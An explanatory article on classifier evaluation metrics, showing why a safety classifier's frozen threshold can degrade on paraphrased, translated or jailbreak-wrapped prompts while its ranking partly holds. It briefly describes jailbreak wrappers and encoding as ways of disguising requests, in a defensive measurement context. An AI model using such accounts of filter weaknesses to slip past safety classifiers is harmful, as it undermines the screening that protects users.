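# Why a classifier's decision threshold can fail on new data when its ranking still holds

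## What do a threshold, AUROC, F1 and calibration each measure?

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes. Most classifiers give each input a number, called the score, and compare it with a cut-off, called the decision threshold. Spam filters, many medical risk models, and the safety classifiers that screen prompts before they reach a large language model all work this way. A safety classifier gives higher scores to prompts that look more harmful and flags every prompt that scores above the threshold.

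Developers choose a threshold on one collection of data, the source domain, and apply it to another, the target domain, where people may phrase things differently, write in another language, or deliberately disguise a request. The scores and the threshold may not work equally well on the target data. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a harmfulness score from attention patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and tested it on paraphrased, translated and adversarially written prompts. On most of these, the score still ranked most harmful prompts above most harmless ones, but the old threshold performed markedly worse than it had on the source data.

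Those claims concern different measures, which are easy to confuse. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) sort 32 measures into five families: ranking (which they call discrimination), calibration, a mixture of the two, classification at a threshold, and clinical usefulness. AUROC belongs to the first family and F1 to the fourth.

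### Ten prompts and one threshold

The prompts and scores below are invented. A person has labelled each prompt as harmful or not, and the last column shows the outcome at a threshold of 0.5.

| | Prompt | Score | Label | Outcome at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Instructions for a pipe bomb | 0.95 | harmful | true positive |
| B | A phishing email posing as a bank | 0.85 | harmful | true positive |
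| C | How to kill a frozen Python process | 0.70 | harmless | false positive |
| D | Opening a neighbour's lock unnoticed | 0.65 | harmful | true positive |
| E | Plot summary of a heist film | 0.55 | harmless | false positive |
| F | A bedtime story that contains a nerve-agent recipe | 0.40 | harmful | false negative |
| G | Side effects of ibuprofen | 0.30 | harmless | true negative |
| H | History of the Enigma machine | 0.20 | harmless | true negative |
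| I | A recipe for lentil soup | 0.10 | harmless | true negative |
| J | "Good morning" in Spanish | 0.05 | harmless | true negative |

Four of the ten prompts are harmful, so the prevalence, the share of inputs that are harmful, is 0.4. Prevalence is a property of the data and can vary a lot even within one study. Luo and colleagues trained on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, a prevalence of 0.5. Their held-out test split, from the same pool, had 2,671 harmful and 774 harmless prompts, a prevalence of 0.78.

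Counting the outcomes gives the four cells of what statisticians call a confusion table.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 true positives (TP) | 1 false negative (FN) |
| Harmless | 2 false positives (FP) | 4 true negatives (TN) |

Four measures follow from these cells:

- Recall, also known as the true positive rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 3/4 = 0.75.
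- The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 2/6 = 0.33.
- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful: TP / (TP + FP) = 3/5 = 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 6/9 = 0.67.

Recall and the false positive rate together make up the operating point, here (0.75, 0.33). Changing the threshold changes the operating point but not the classifier's scores. At a threshold of 0.6, the classifier no longer flags the heist film, and F1 rises to 0.75. At 0.35, it flags the heist film again but also correctly flags the nerve-agent story, which brings recall to 1 and F1 to 0.80.

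F1 has well-known defects. It ignores true negatives, so a thousand more soup recipes, all correctly let through, would leave it at 0.67. It also gives missed harmful prompts and false alarms equal weight, whatever their consequences in practice. Van Calster and colleagues checked whether each of their 32 measures has its best expected value when the probabilities are correct, and whether it is either purely statistical or properly accounts for the consequences of each kind of error. F1 was the only measure that failed both checks. The researchers would set the threshold according to the consequences of each error. For example, surgeons who operate aggressively on any ovarian tumour with at least a 10% chance of malignancy accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

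That is a serious objection to choosing a filter by its F1. It matters less when checking whether an old threshold still suits new data, because a badly placed threshold does affect F1, but other things affect it too.

### AUROC as a count of pairs

AUROC leaves thresholds out. Take every possible pair of one harmful and one harmless prompt, and count the pairs in which the harmful prompt has the higher score:

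AUROC = (pairs with the harmful prompt on top + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of harmful prompts × number of harmless prompts)

The table holds 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. Prompts A and B each score higher than all six harmless prompts. D scores higher than five, all but the Python question, and F scores higher than four, all but the Python question and the heist film. That makes 6 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 21 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 21/24 = 0.875. This calculation doesn't use the 0.5 cut-off or any other. Only the order of the scores matters, so dividing them all by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged.

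AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the share of pairs of one positive and one negative example that the classifier orders correctly. AUROC is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for a perfect ranking.

A deployed filter operates at a single point on the ROC curve, and that point can be poor even when the area under the curve is nearly 1. *RankShift* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in computer logs, reports an AUROC of 0.983 on a log collection named Thunderbird. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, however, the detector caught only 21.3% of the anomalies. These results are compatible because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while 21.3% is the recall at one. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detection (jailbreaks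 are prompts written to get a model past its safety training), likewise treats a change in AUROC as a change in ranking, and a change in the true positive rate as a change in coverage at the selected operating point.

AUROC also depends on the label used. Luo and colleagues scored harmful requests placed in jailbreak wrappers, such as a role-play or a claim of authority. The AUROC for separating these from wrapped harmless requests was 0.803. They then set the harmless requests aside and relabelled the 100 wrapped harmful ones by whether the attack had worked on Llama. The 27 successful attacks outscored the 73 failed ones in only 22% of pairs. A score can therefore be good at detecting harmful intent but worse than chance at detecting which attacks succeed. The table of ten prompts uses harmful intent as its label.

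Some researchers advise against AUROC when one class is rare, because it can be high for a classifier whose precision would be low. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that AUROC measures only ranking, and that the ranking is no less real when one class is rare. They concede that no value of AUROC is high enough to establish that a model is useful. Both points seem right, and they suggest that statements such as "F1 fell further than AUROC" need some care, because the two metrics have different scales. Flagging all ten prompts in the table would take no skill and give an F1 of 0.57, whereas an AUROC of 0.57 would be only slightly better than chance.

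### Scores read as probabilities

A threshold of 0.5 looks natural because people read a score of 0.5 as an even chance. Calibration is the extent to which that reading is correct. If a safety classifier is perfectly calibrated, then among all the prompts to which it gives a score of 0.8, exactly 80% are harmful:

P(harmful | score = s) = s, for every s that occurs

Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an old 5-layer one, but its confidence scores were far too high. Part of their explanation is that even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, more confident predictions can still reduce its training loss.

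A classifier can be well calibrated without ranking well, and it can rank well without being well calibrated. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme case of a classifier that returns the prevalence for every input. If all ten prompts scored 0.4, calibration would be perfect, but AUROC would be 0.5 because every pair would be tied. Good ranking with poor calibration matters in practice once somebody applies a threshold. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two heart-risk models on two million British patients, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the customary threshold of 20% risk, the first model, which was well calibrated, selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the second, which overestimated risk, selected 206.

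Three statistics turn up regularly in this literature, and each catches something different. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the score sᵢ and the label yᵢ, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The scores for the ten prompts give a Brier score of 0.144, compared with 0.240 for the constant score of 0.4. Ranking and calibration both affect the Brier score, so you can't tell from a poor value alone which of them is the problem.

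Expected calibration error (ECE) isolates calibration by grouping prompts with similar scores into bins. In each bin b, which holds n_b of the n prompts, one takes the distance between the mean score and the observed share of harmful prompts, and then averages over the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share harmful in b − mean score in b|

With one bin below 0.5 and one above, the ten prompts have mean scores of 0.21 and 0.74 and harmful shares of 0.20 and 0.60. The distances are 0.01 and 0.14, and ECE is 0.075. (Guo and colleagues use a related form for many classes, which compares confidence in the predicted class with accuracy. A score of 0.05 then counts as 95% confidence in "harmless".)

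ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Splitting each of the two bins in half raises ECE on the same ten prompts to 0.175. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning a classifier's output can only lower its calibration error, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin, so coarse bins understate the error. In small samples, fine bins can overstate it, because a bin that holds a single prompt looks badly calibrated at almost any score. ECE values from studies with different bins or very different sample sizes are therefore hard to compare.

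The recalibration slope needs no bins. One fits a logistic regression of the label on the log-odds of the score:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × ln(s / (1 − s)), where P is the probability that the prompt is harmful

The slope is β. Its ideal value is 1, with an intercept α of 0. The scores are not extreme enough if the slope is above 1 and too extreme if it is below 1, in which case the high scores should be lower and the low ones higher. In the 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues describe a coronary disease model that had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on patients in Innsbruck. The ten prompts give a slope of about 1.36, but the standard error is near 0.9, so the estimate is almost uninformative. For a full calibration curve, the 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without.

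A calibration slope of 1 does not prove that the scores are calibrated. Halving the odds behind every score changes every probability but not the slope, because only the intercept shifts. *Validation of clinical prediction models* (2020) found that 17 of 33 recent papers had used the slope as their only measure of calibration, and advises against doing so.

### How new data can differ from old

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels between two sources of data. Shifts are usually classified by what stays fixed.

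In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but any given input is as likely to be harmful as it was before. For example, a chatbot that opens to hospital staff will receive more questions about overdoses, but the meaning of each question stays the same. In prior probability shift, also called label shift, the share of harmful inputs changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. Copying each of the six harmless prompts once, for instance, lowers prevalence from 0.4 to 0.25. Recall, the false positive rate and AUROC do not change, but precision drops from 0.60 to 0.43 and F1 from 0.67 to 0.55. The two-bin ECE more than doubles, to 0.17.

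Finally, the scores within each class may change, as they do when prompts are paraphrased, translated or disguised. A reworded phishing request may score 0.45 where the original scored 0.85, and a reworded soup recipe may score higher than the original. Luo and colleagues applied each transformation to both harmful and harmless prompts, because otherwise a classifier that detected only the transformation could appear to detect harm.

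*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the same change can meet the definitions of both covariate shift and prior probability shift. To avoid this overlap, it uses "covariate shift" only when the distribution within the classes also changes. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) adds that, in the setting it studies, the two cannot be distinguished from the data alone.

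Whether paraphrasing a prompt counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on whether one looks at the text or the score. A human reader gives the reworded prompt the same label as before, so at the level of text this is covariate shift. But the threshold acts on the score, and a score of 0.45 may now go with harm much more often than it used to. At that level, the relation between score and label has changed, which the literature calls concept shift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that moving all instances in one direction can be enough to cause concept shift.

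### Frozen, relocated and oracle thresholds

Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) stress in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that someone has to set the threshold before seeing new data, and that the best threshold for the old data may be far from the best one for the new. Comparing different ways of choosing the threshold shows how much performance is lost in moving to new data.

Suppose the ten prompts are the target domain, and 0.5 was the best threshold on an earlier source domain. The classifier and threshold, carried over unchanged, form a frozen decision rule, which has an F1 of 0.67 on the ten prompts. An analyst who knows all ten labels can try every threshold and keep the best one, called the oracle threshold. Here, any threshold from 0.30 up to just below 0.40 is best, with an F1 of 0.80. The threshold gap is the difference between the two F1 scores, 0.13. A deployed system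 can't count on reaching the oracle F1. In small samples the oracle F1 is also inflated, because the threshold is fitted to chance features of the same prompts used to measure it.

A relocated threshold is one that the developer chooses again for the target domain, usually using a limited number of labels, without changing the scores. Suppose the developer gets labels for B, D, E and H. The two harmful prompts score 0.65 or more and the two harmless ones 0.55 or less, so 0.60 is a sensible new threshold. It gives an F1 of 0.75 over all ten prompts, though a fair test would exclude the four used to choose it. Luo and colleagues relocate the threshold on a larger scale, using a labelled 20% slice of the target data. They also use a threshold frozen at 0.5 and compute an oracle threshold.

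### What moves each measure

In the table below, a change in prevalence means prior probability shift, with the distribution of scores within each class held fixed.

| Measure | Depends on the threshold | Depends on prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | yes | no |
| False positive rate | yes | no |
| Precision | yes | yes |
| F1 | yes | yes |
| Brier score | no | yes |
| ECE | no | yes |
| Recalibration slope | no | only where the logistic curve fits badly |
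| AUROC | no | no |

A change in prevalence multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor at every score, which adds a constant to the log-odds. If the logistic curve describes the data well, the intercept changes by that constant and the slope stays the same.

F1 depends on both the threshold and how common harmful prompts are, so a drop in F1 is not enough to tell whether the threshold is now in the wrong place or harmful prompts have become rarer. A change in the scores within each class can change every measure in the table, but it can also leave AUROC unchanged.

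## How can the ranking stay good while F1 falls?

Dividing the ten scores in the earlier table by 100 keeps their order but lowers the highest score to 0.0095. A threshold of 0.5 then flags nothing, and F1 falls from 0.67 to 0. Many other changes to the scores, most of them less obvious, can also lower F1 without changing the order.

### Why AUROC is unaffected

Suppose that every score s becomes g(s) on the new data, where g is a strictly increasing function, meaning that g(a) > g(b) whenever a > b. Adding a constant is one example, and taking the logarithm of positive scores is another. Now take any harmful prompt, with score a, and any harmless one, with score b:

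- If a > b, then g(a) > g(b), and the pair still counts as 1.
- If a = b, then g(a) = g(b), and the pair still counts as ½.
- If a < b, then g(a) < g(b), and the pair still counts as 0.

Every pair contributes what it did before, so the total is the same, and so is AUROC.

The same change can alter the decisions made at a fixed threshold t. After the change, the filter flags a prompt when g(s) > t. If u is the old score that g turns into t, so that g(u) = t, this condition is the same as s > u. Keeping t on the new scores therefore has the same effect as moving the threshold from t to u on the old scores. Every prompt whose old score lay between t and u gets a different decision. If g puts every score on the same side of t, the filter flags everything or nothing.

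Changing the threshold from t to g(t) restores every old decision, because g(s) > g(t) exactly when s > t. For the ten divided scores, the new threshold is 0.005. Because this works for any t, the whole ROC curve stays the same, and so does the best achievable F1 if prevalence is unchanged. Transforming the scores while keeping the old threshold can also raise F1. If the ten scores were replaced by their square roots, a threshold of 0.5 would flag seven prompts, including all four harmful ones, and F1 would rise to 0.73.

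The proof requires one function g for all prompts. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, point out that applying a different increasing function to each group of inputs can change the order across groups. Real paraphrasing can change scores even less regularly. Two prompts that both scored 0.6 may drop to 0.5 and 0.3, and such uneven changes can reverse the order of some pairs. AUROC can still stay the same if as many pairs become correctly ordered as become incorrectly ordered. An unchanged AUROC is therefore consistent with an order-preserving change but doesn't prove that one took place.

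### Two bell curves

Suppose that harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0, harmful scores one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1, and that the classes are equal in size. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one is then normal with mean 2 and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(2/√2) = 0.921, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z

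With equal classes, F1 depends only on recall r and the false positive rate f:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

A threshold of 1, midway between the means, gives a recall of 0.841 and a false positive rate of 0.159, so F1 is 0.841. The table shows how these figures change when both classes move down by 1, and when only the harmful class does.

| | Means (harmless, harmful) | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 | AUROC |
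|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source domain | 0, 2 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.921 |
| Both move, frozen threshold | −1, 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 0.956 | 0.657 | 0.921 |
| Both move, relocated threshold | −1, 1 | 0 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.921 |
| Harmful scores move, frozen threshold | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.159 | 0.759 | 0.603 | 0.760 |
| Harmful scores move, oracle threshold | 0, 1 | −0.08 | 0.860 | 0.532 | 0.618 | 0.719 | 0.760 |

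When the scores of both classes shift, the frozen threshold misses half of the harmful prompts. Precision rises to 0.956, but F1 drops to 0.657, slightly below the 0.667 that comes from flagging every prompt when the classes are equal in size. Moving the threshold to 0 fully restores F1.

When only the harmful scores move, recall at the old threshold is again 0.500, so a developer who monitored only recall could not tell this case from the other. But the two classes now overlap more, and AUROC is Φ(1/√2) = 0.760. No threshold restores the old F1. The best one gives 0.719 but flags more than half of the harmless prompts, which few operators would accept.

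### Splitting an F1 loss

Write S(t) for F1 on the source domain at threshold t, and T(t) for F1 on the target domain. S* and T* are the best values that any threshold gives on each, and t₀ is the frozen threshold. The loss then splits exactly:

S(t₀) − T(t₀) = [T* − T(t₀)] + [S* − T*] − [S* − S(t₀)]

The first bracket is the threshold gap, and the second is the change in the best attainable F1. The last corrects for the frozen threshold, t₀, not being quite the best on the source domain either, and it is zero if the developer chose t₀ by maximising F1 there. In the bell-curve example the correction is 0.003, because a threshold of 1 makes the fewest errors but a threshold of 0.84 gives a slightly higher F1 of 0.844.

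| | Threshold gap | Change in best F1 | Correction | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes move | 0.188 | 0 | −0.003 | 0.185 |
| Only harmful scores move | 0.116 | 0.125 | −0.003 | 0.238 |

A large threshold gap is encouraging only if the ranking is also good. If the scores on the target domain are pure noise and all fall below t₀, the frozen rule flags nothing and has an F1 of 0. The oracle threshold flags everything, which at prevalence π gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), or 0.667 when the classes are equally common. The threshold gap is then 0.667 although AUROC is 0.5. An analyst who saw only the gap would conclude that moving the threshold could fix the classifier, but the adjusted filter would block all traffic. The gap also doesn't identify a cause, because a change in prevalence can move the best threshold for F1 too.

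The change in best F1 measures a loss that no single threshold can recover, but it doesn't depend on ranking alone. If the share of harmful prompts in the example's source domain falls from 50% to 10%, the best F1 falls from 0.844 to 0.612, while AUROC stays at 0.921. Even if the share stays at 50%, best F1 can change while AUROC doesn't, because ROC curves of different shapes can have the same area under them. For example, if the harmful scores have mean 4.47 and standard deviation 3 and the harmless scores are unchanged, AUROC is still 0.921, but the best F1 is 0.881.

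A test of fake-news classifiers in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) illustrates both problems. Verma trained a simple word-based classifier on news articles and applied it to articles on other topics. F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807. The oracle threshold would have given 0.889, so the threshold gap was 0.082 and the change in best F1 was about 0.102. But the share of fake articles had also fallen, from 46% to 12%. When Verma discarded enough real articles to restore the old share, the frozen rule had an F1 of 0.943, so poorer ranking can account for at most about 0.048 of the loss.

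Verma also reports that average precision, the mean precision over different levels of recall, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475, and treats this as a loss of ranking quality that prevalence cannot affect. This is a mistake, because average precision falls with prevalence, just as precision does. The ranking probably did get somewhat worse, given how different the topics were, but the 5.2-point drop does not separate that loss from the effect of prevalence.

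### Rankings across domains

AUROC compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, and the choice of prompts can affect the result as much as the classifier does. In the earlier case where both classes move down by 1, AUROC is 0.921 on both the source and target domains. A single AUROC calculated on an equal mix of the two domains is 0.897, lower than in either domain alone.

The reason is that half of the pairs now combine prompts from different domains. A harmful source prompt outscores a harmless target prompt 98% of the time, but a harmful target prompt outscores a harmless source prompt only 76% of the time. *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a 2026 study of reasoning in language models, writes the relation as an identity:

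pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC

λ is the share of pairs whose members come from the same group. In the example, λ is ½, the between-domain AUROC is 0.872, and the identity gives ½ × 0.921 + ½ × 0.872 = 0.897.

The between-group part can be far worse than that. Movahhedrad and colleagues construct a score that ranks perfectly inside every group but gives each group a separate range of values, well apart from the others. If there are K groups of equal size and half of the examples in each are positive, the pooled AUROC is ½ + 1/(2K). With ten groups it is 0.55, barely above chance.

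Pooling can also make a score look better than it is. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives an example with points on a map. The horizontal coordinate has an AUROC of 0.73 over the whole map, but 0.47 and 0.50 in the map's two parts. It does no better than chance within either part and only identifies which part has more points. Similarly, a safety classifier could get a good pooled AUROC just by recognising which collection a prompt came from, if most of the harmful test prompts came from one collection and most of the harmless ones from another.

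Such reversals also occur in real data. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty on four question-answering tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method had the higher AUROC within every task but the lower pooled AUROC for some mixture of the tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether to report pooled AUROC or AUROC within each dataset. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) rejects pooled AUROC as a headline result because pooling mixes the ability to rank answers with differences in difficulty between datasets. It averages the AUROC of each dataset instead. Movahhedrad and colleagues make the choice depend on use, which seems the better rule for thresholds. A filter with one threshold for all its traffic in effect compares prompts across domains, so pooled AUROC is relevant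 to it. If the developer can set a separate threshold for the target domain, AUROC within that domain is the relevant figure. In the example, a single threshold of 0.5 for both domains gives an F1 of 0.812, compared with 0.841 when each domain has its own.

### Matched pairs

Some tests match each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic and count how often the harmful member scores higher. The result resembles AUROC, but it leaves out every comparison between different pairs. Here are three invented pairs:

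| Topic | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Infect a rival's server: 0.9 | Analyse a captured virus: 0.8 |
| Locks | Enter a neighbour's flat: 0.6 | Replace a jammed lock: 0.5 |
| Medicines | Sedate someone secretly: 0.3 | Check a safe dose: 0.2 |

All three pairs are in the right order, so pair ranking is perfect. But AUROC, which compares all nine combinations of a harmful and a harmless request, is only 6/9 = 0.67. Every threshold also produces errors. A threshold of 0.85 misses two harmful requests, 0.25 flags two harmless ones, and 0.55 produces one error of each kind.

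The score in this table mostly measures topic, with a small addition for harm. Subtracting one pair member's score from the other's cancels the effect of topic, but comparing a single request's score with a threshold does not. Suppose both members of each pair in the bell-curve example share a topic offset, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Pair ranking stays at 0.921 because the offset cancels. Across pairs, though, each class now has a standard deviation of √5, and AUROC falls to Φ(2/√10) = 0.736.

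In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) found this pattern in safety probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Schwarz fitted one probe to each of five models, using harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Schwarz set each probe's threshold at the fifth percentile of its scores on 100 more harmful requests, so that it would catch about 95% of them. Schwarz then applied the probes and thresholds, unchanged, to Twin-70, a set of 70 pairs of requests that share a topic and have similar phrasing but call for different actions.

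To test whether a better threshold would help, Schwarz divided the pairs into five parts, chose a threshold on four and measured errors on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used for testing. The balanced error is the average of the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless requests flagged. The column for the old threshold below comes from Schwarz's error counts.

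| Model | AUROC, broad test data | AUROC, Twin-70 | Pairs in the right order | Balanced error, old threshold | Balanced error, refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 0.493 | 0.329 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 0.500 | 0.329 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 0.436 | 0.229 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 0.486 | 0.286 |
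| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 0.371 | 0.229 |

A filter that flags everything has a balanced error of 0.5, and the old thresholds came close to doing that. On Llama, the probe caught all 70 harmful requests but also flagged 69 of the 70 harmless ones. Refitting the threshold removed between a third and a half of the balanced error. Much of the rest came from overlap between the scores of different pairs, which pair ranking does not measure. The Qwen 32B probe ranked 93% of pairs correctly but misclassified 23% of requests even with a refitted threshold.

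The overlap is a property of these probes, not necessarily of the models. Schwarz also tried a probe that corrects for correlations between activations and fitted it to a larger reference collection. On the three models tested, it ordered all 70 pairs correctly and, with refitted thresholds, greatly reduced the balanced error, to between 0.07 and 0.09. The remaining error shows that a probe can order every pair correctly and still misclassify some examples.

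The pairs may be unreliable because language models drafted them, no second person checked the labels, and an automated judge found the two requests in a pair similarly phrased only 72% of the time. Differences in wording may therefore have made some pairs easier or harder to order than the topic and action alone would have.

### Schroedinger's threshold

The mismatch between ranking and decisions had already appeared in tests of faithfulness metrics, which score how closely a generated text, such as a summary, follows its source. The TRUE benchmark recommended comparing these metrics by AUROC, partly because AUROC requires no threshold. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, asked whether the metric with the best AUROC would also make the best decisions once someone had to choose a threshold.

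Opitz took eleven metrics and nine of TRUE's datasets, which cover summaries, dialogue and paraphrases. For each dataset in turn, Opitz used Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to labelled scores, on the other eight datasets. The curve turned each score on the ninth dataset into a probability, and Opitz counted a text as faithful if its probability was above 0.5. The accuracy of these decisions estimates the accuracy a user could expect on new data.

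The metrics ranked differently by accuracy than by AUROC, even at the top. ANLI, a large language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, had the highest mean AUROC, at 0.815, while Q2, which generates and answers questions about the text, came third with 0.807. By accuracy, Q2 came first with 75.0% and ANLI second with 74.0%. That difference is small, and Opitz reports the same value of Cohen's kappa for both, 0.407, when measuring agreement corrected for chance.

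A larger reversal, on a summarisation dataset named mnbm, is less informative. The word-overlap metric BLEU ranked last by AUROC, with 0.493, and second by accuracy, with 89.8%. Three other metrics had exactly the same accuracy, which suggests that all four put every text in the majority class. Doing so gives high accuracy when one class is much larger, even if the metric can't tell the classes apart.

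Stronger evidence comes from changing the calibration data. Opitz fitted the logistic curve first to labels from part of the same dataset as the test texts, and then to labels from the other datasets. Mean accuracy over the eleven metrics was 72.3% with the same dataset and 64.0% with the others. The metrics and their scores were the same in both cases, so most of the difference must come from where the fitted curve placed the cut-off. AUROC roughly agreed with accuracy only when the calibration data came from the same dataset.

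Later studies have found similar problems in related tasks. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) tested methods for detecting hallucinations (false statements by a language model) by setting thresholds on one question-answering dataset and applying them to three others. Across 96 such transfers, the best method tested had a balanced accuracy of 69.3%, where chance is 50%. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that the best threshold for a classifier of malicious prompts ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

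F1 can be low after a threshold is moved to new data because positive cases are rare there, even if the threshold is not at fault. *HalluScan* (2026) moved thresholds for hallucination detectors between subject areas and obtained F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85 in some areas but 0.06 on commonsense questions. Only 5 of the 200 commonsense answers contained hallucinations, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.05. The study attributes most of the pattern to class frequency.

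Sometimes the threshold hardly matters. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that check whether citations are genuine. For seven of eight models, replacing the default threshold of 0.5 with the best one raised F1 by less than 0.35 percentage points. These models gave only a few distinct confidence values, so moving the threshold changed few decisions. The eighth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained 8.2 points, but its false positive rate rose as high as 34%. A small gain did not imply a good ranking. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.34 points and had an AUROC of 0.834, while Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.09 points and had an AUROC of 0.927.

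## What happens to F1 under paraphrase, translation and adversarial rewriting?

F1 usually falls when people reword prompts, translate them or disguise them. In most tests that measured both F1 and ranking, the ranking also got worse, so the threshold is rarely the only cause. Luo and colleagues measured AUROC, calibration and F1 on the same rewritten prompts, so their results can be used to estimate how much the threshold contributed to the drop in F1.

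### A harmfulness score and its test sets

When a language model processes a prompt, each attention head assigns a weight to every earlier position. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. Luo and colleagues insert three learned vectors into the system part of the prompt, outside the user's text, and record how much weight each head assigns to them at the prompt's final position. 100 decision trees then turn the 1,024 weights into a score between 0 and 1. The vectors stay in the same place when the user's text changes, so rewriting that text can't change where the attention is measured.

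The researchers trained the vectors and the trees on BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts with safety labels. They then paraphrased held-out BeaverTails prompts or translated them into Chinese and French. As a control, they used an English round trip, translating the text and then translating it back into English.

The WildJailbreak test set is a separate collection of prompts that use jailbreak tactics. The researchers list it among the shifts that preserve meaning, but its requests differ from those in BeaverTails in more than wording. A drop in F1 on WildJailbreak can therefore come from new topics or a new mix of classes as well as from adversarial phrasing.

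### Why both classes have to change

Luo and colleagues also ran tests in which they encoded only the harmful prompts, for example in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The harmfulness score then had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.89, but it could separate the classes by detecting the encoding instead of harm. A simple measure of how varied the characters are, which uses no language model, separated the same two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.997, although its AUROC on unencoded prompts was 0.513. When they encoded both classes, the harmfulness score did no better than chance.

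A test that rewrites only the harmful prompts also cannot detect new false positives. The harmless prompts keep their wording and therefore their scores, so the false positive rate at a frozen threshold cannot change. The test must rewrite harmless prompts too to show whether, for example, a reworded soup recipe now gets flagged.

### What happened to the score

The table gives the results, with F1 both at the frozen threshold of 0.5 and after relocation using the labelled 20% slice.

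| Domain | AUROC | F1, frozen | F1, relocated | ECE | Recalibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution (BeaverTails) | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.937 | 0.045 | 0.54 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.559 | 0.664 | 0.366 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.734 | 0.769 | 0.203 | 0.32 |
| English round trip | 0.987 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.041 | 0.76 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.719 | 0.247 | 0.43 |
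| French | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.749 | 0.232 | 0.42 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings. They point out that the frozen rule's F1 fell more than the score's AUROC. This is true in all four domains where performance fell, although the two drops differ by only 0.011 on Chinese.

The table supports a weaker conclusion, because no row shows the threshold failing while the ranking held. The score put 1.5% of pairs in the wrong order in distribution, 14.2% on paraphrases, 19.8% on Chinese and 22.2% on French. The ranking was as good as before in only one new domain, the English round trip, and F1 rose slightly there with the threshold unchanged.

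Relocating the threshold didn't help much either. The frozen rule lost 0.191 of F1 on paraphrases, and relocation recovered 0.035 of that. On French it recovered 0.061 of the 0.237 lost, and on Chinese it lowered F1 by a further 0.012. A new threshold can do worse than the old one when the old one was already close to the best and the labelled slice gives a noisy estimate of the best threshold. The table has no error margins for F1, so relocation may have made no real difference on Chinese.

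### How much F1 should a weaker ranking cost?

An F1 loss that exceeds the AUROC loss doesn't prove that the threshold is at fault, because the best attainable F1 can also fall faster than AUROC. The bell-curve model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much. With equal spread in the two classes, the distance d between their means follows from AUROC:

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

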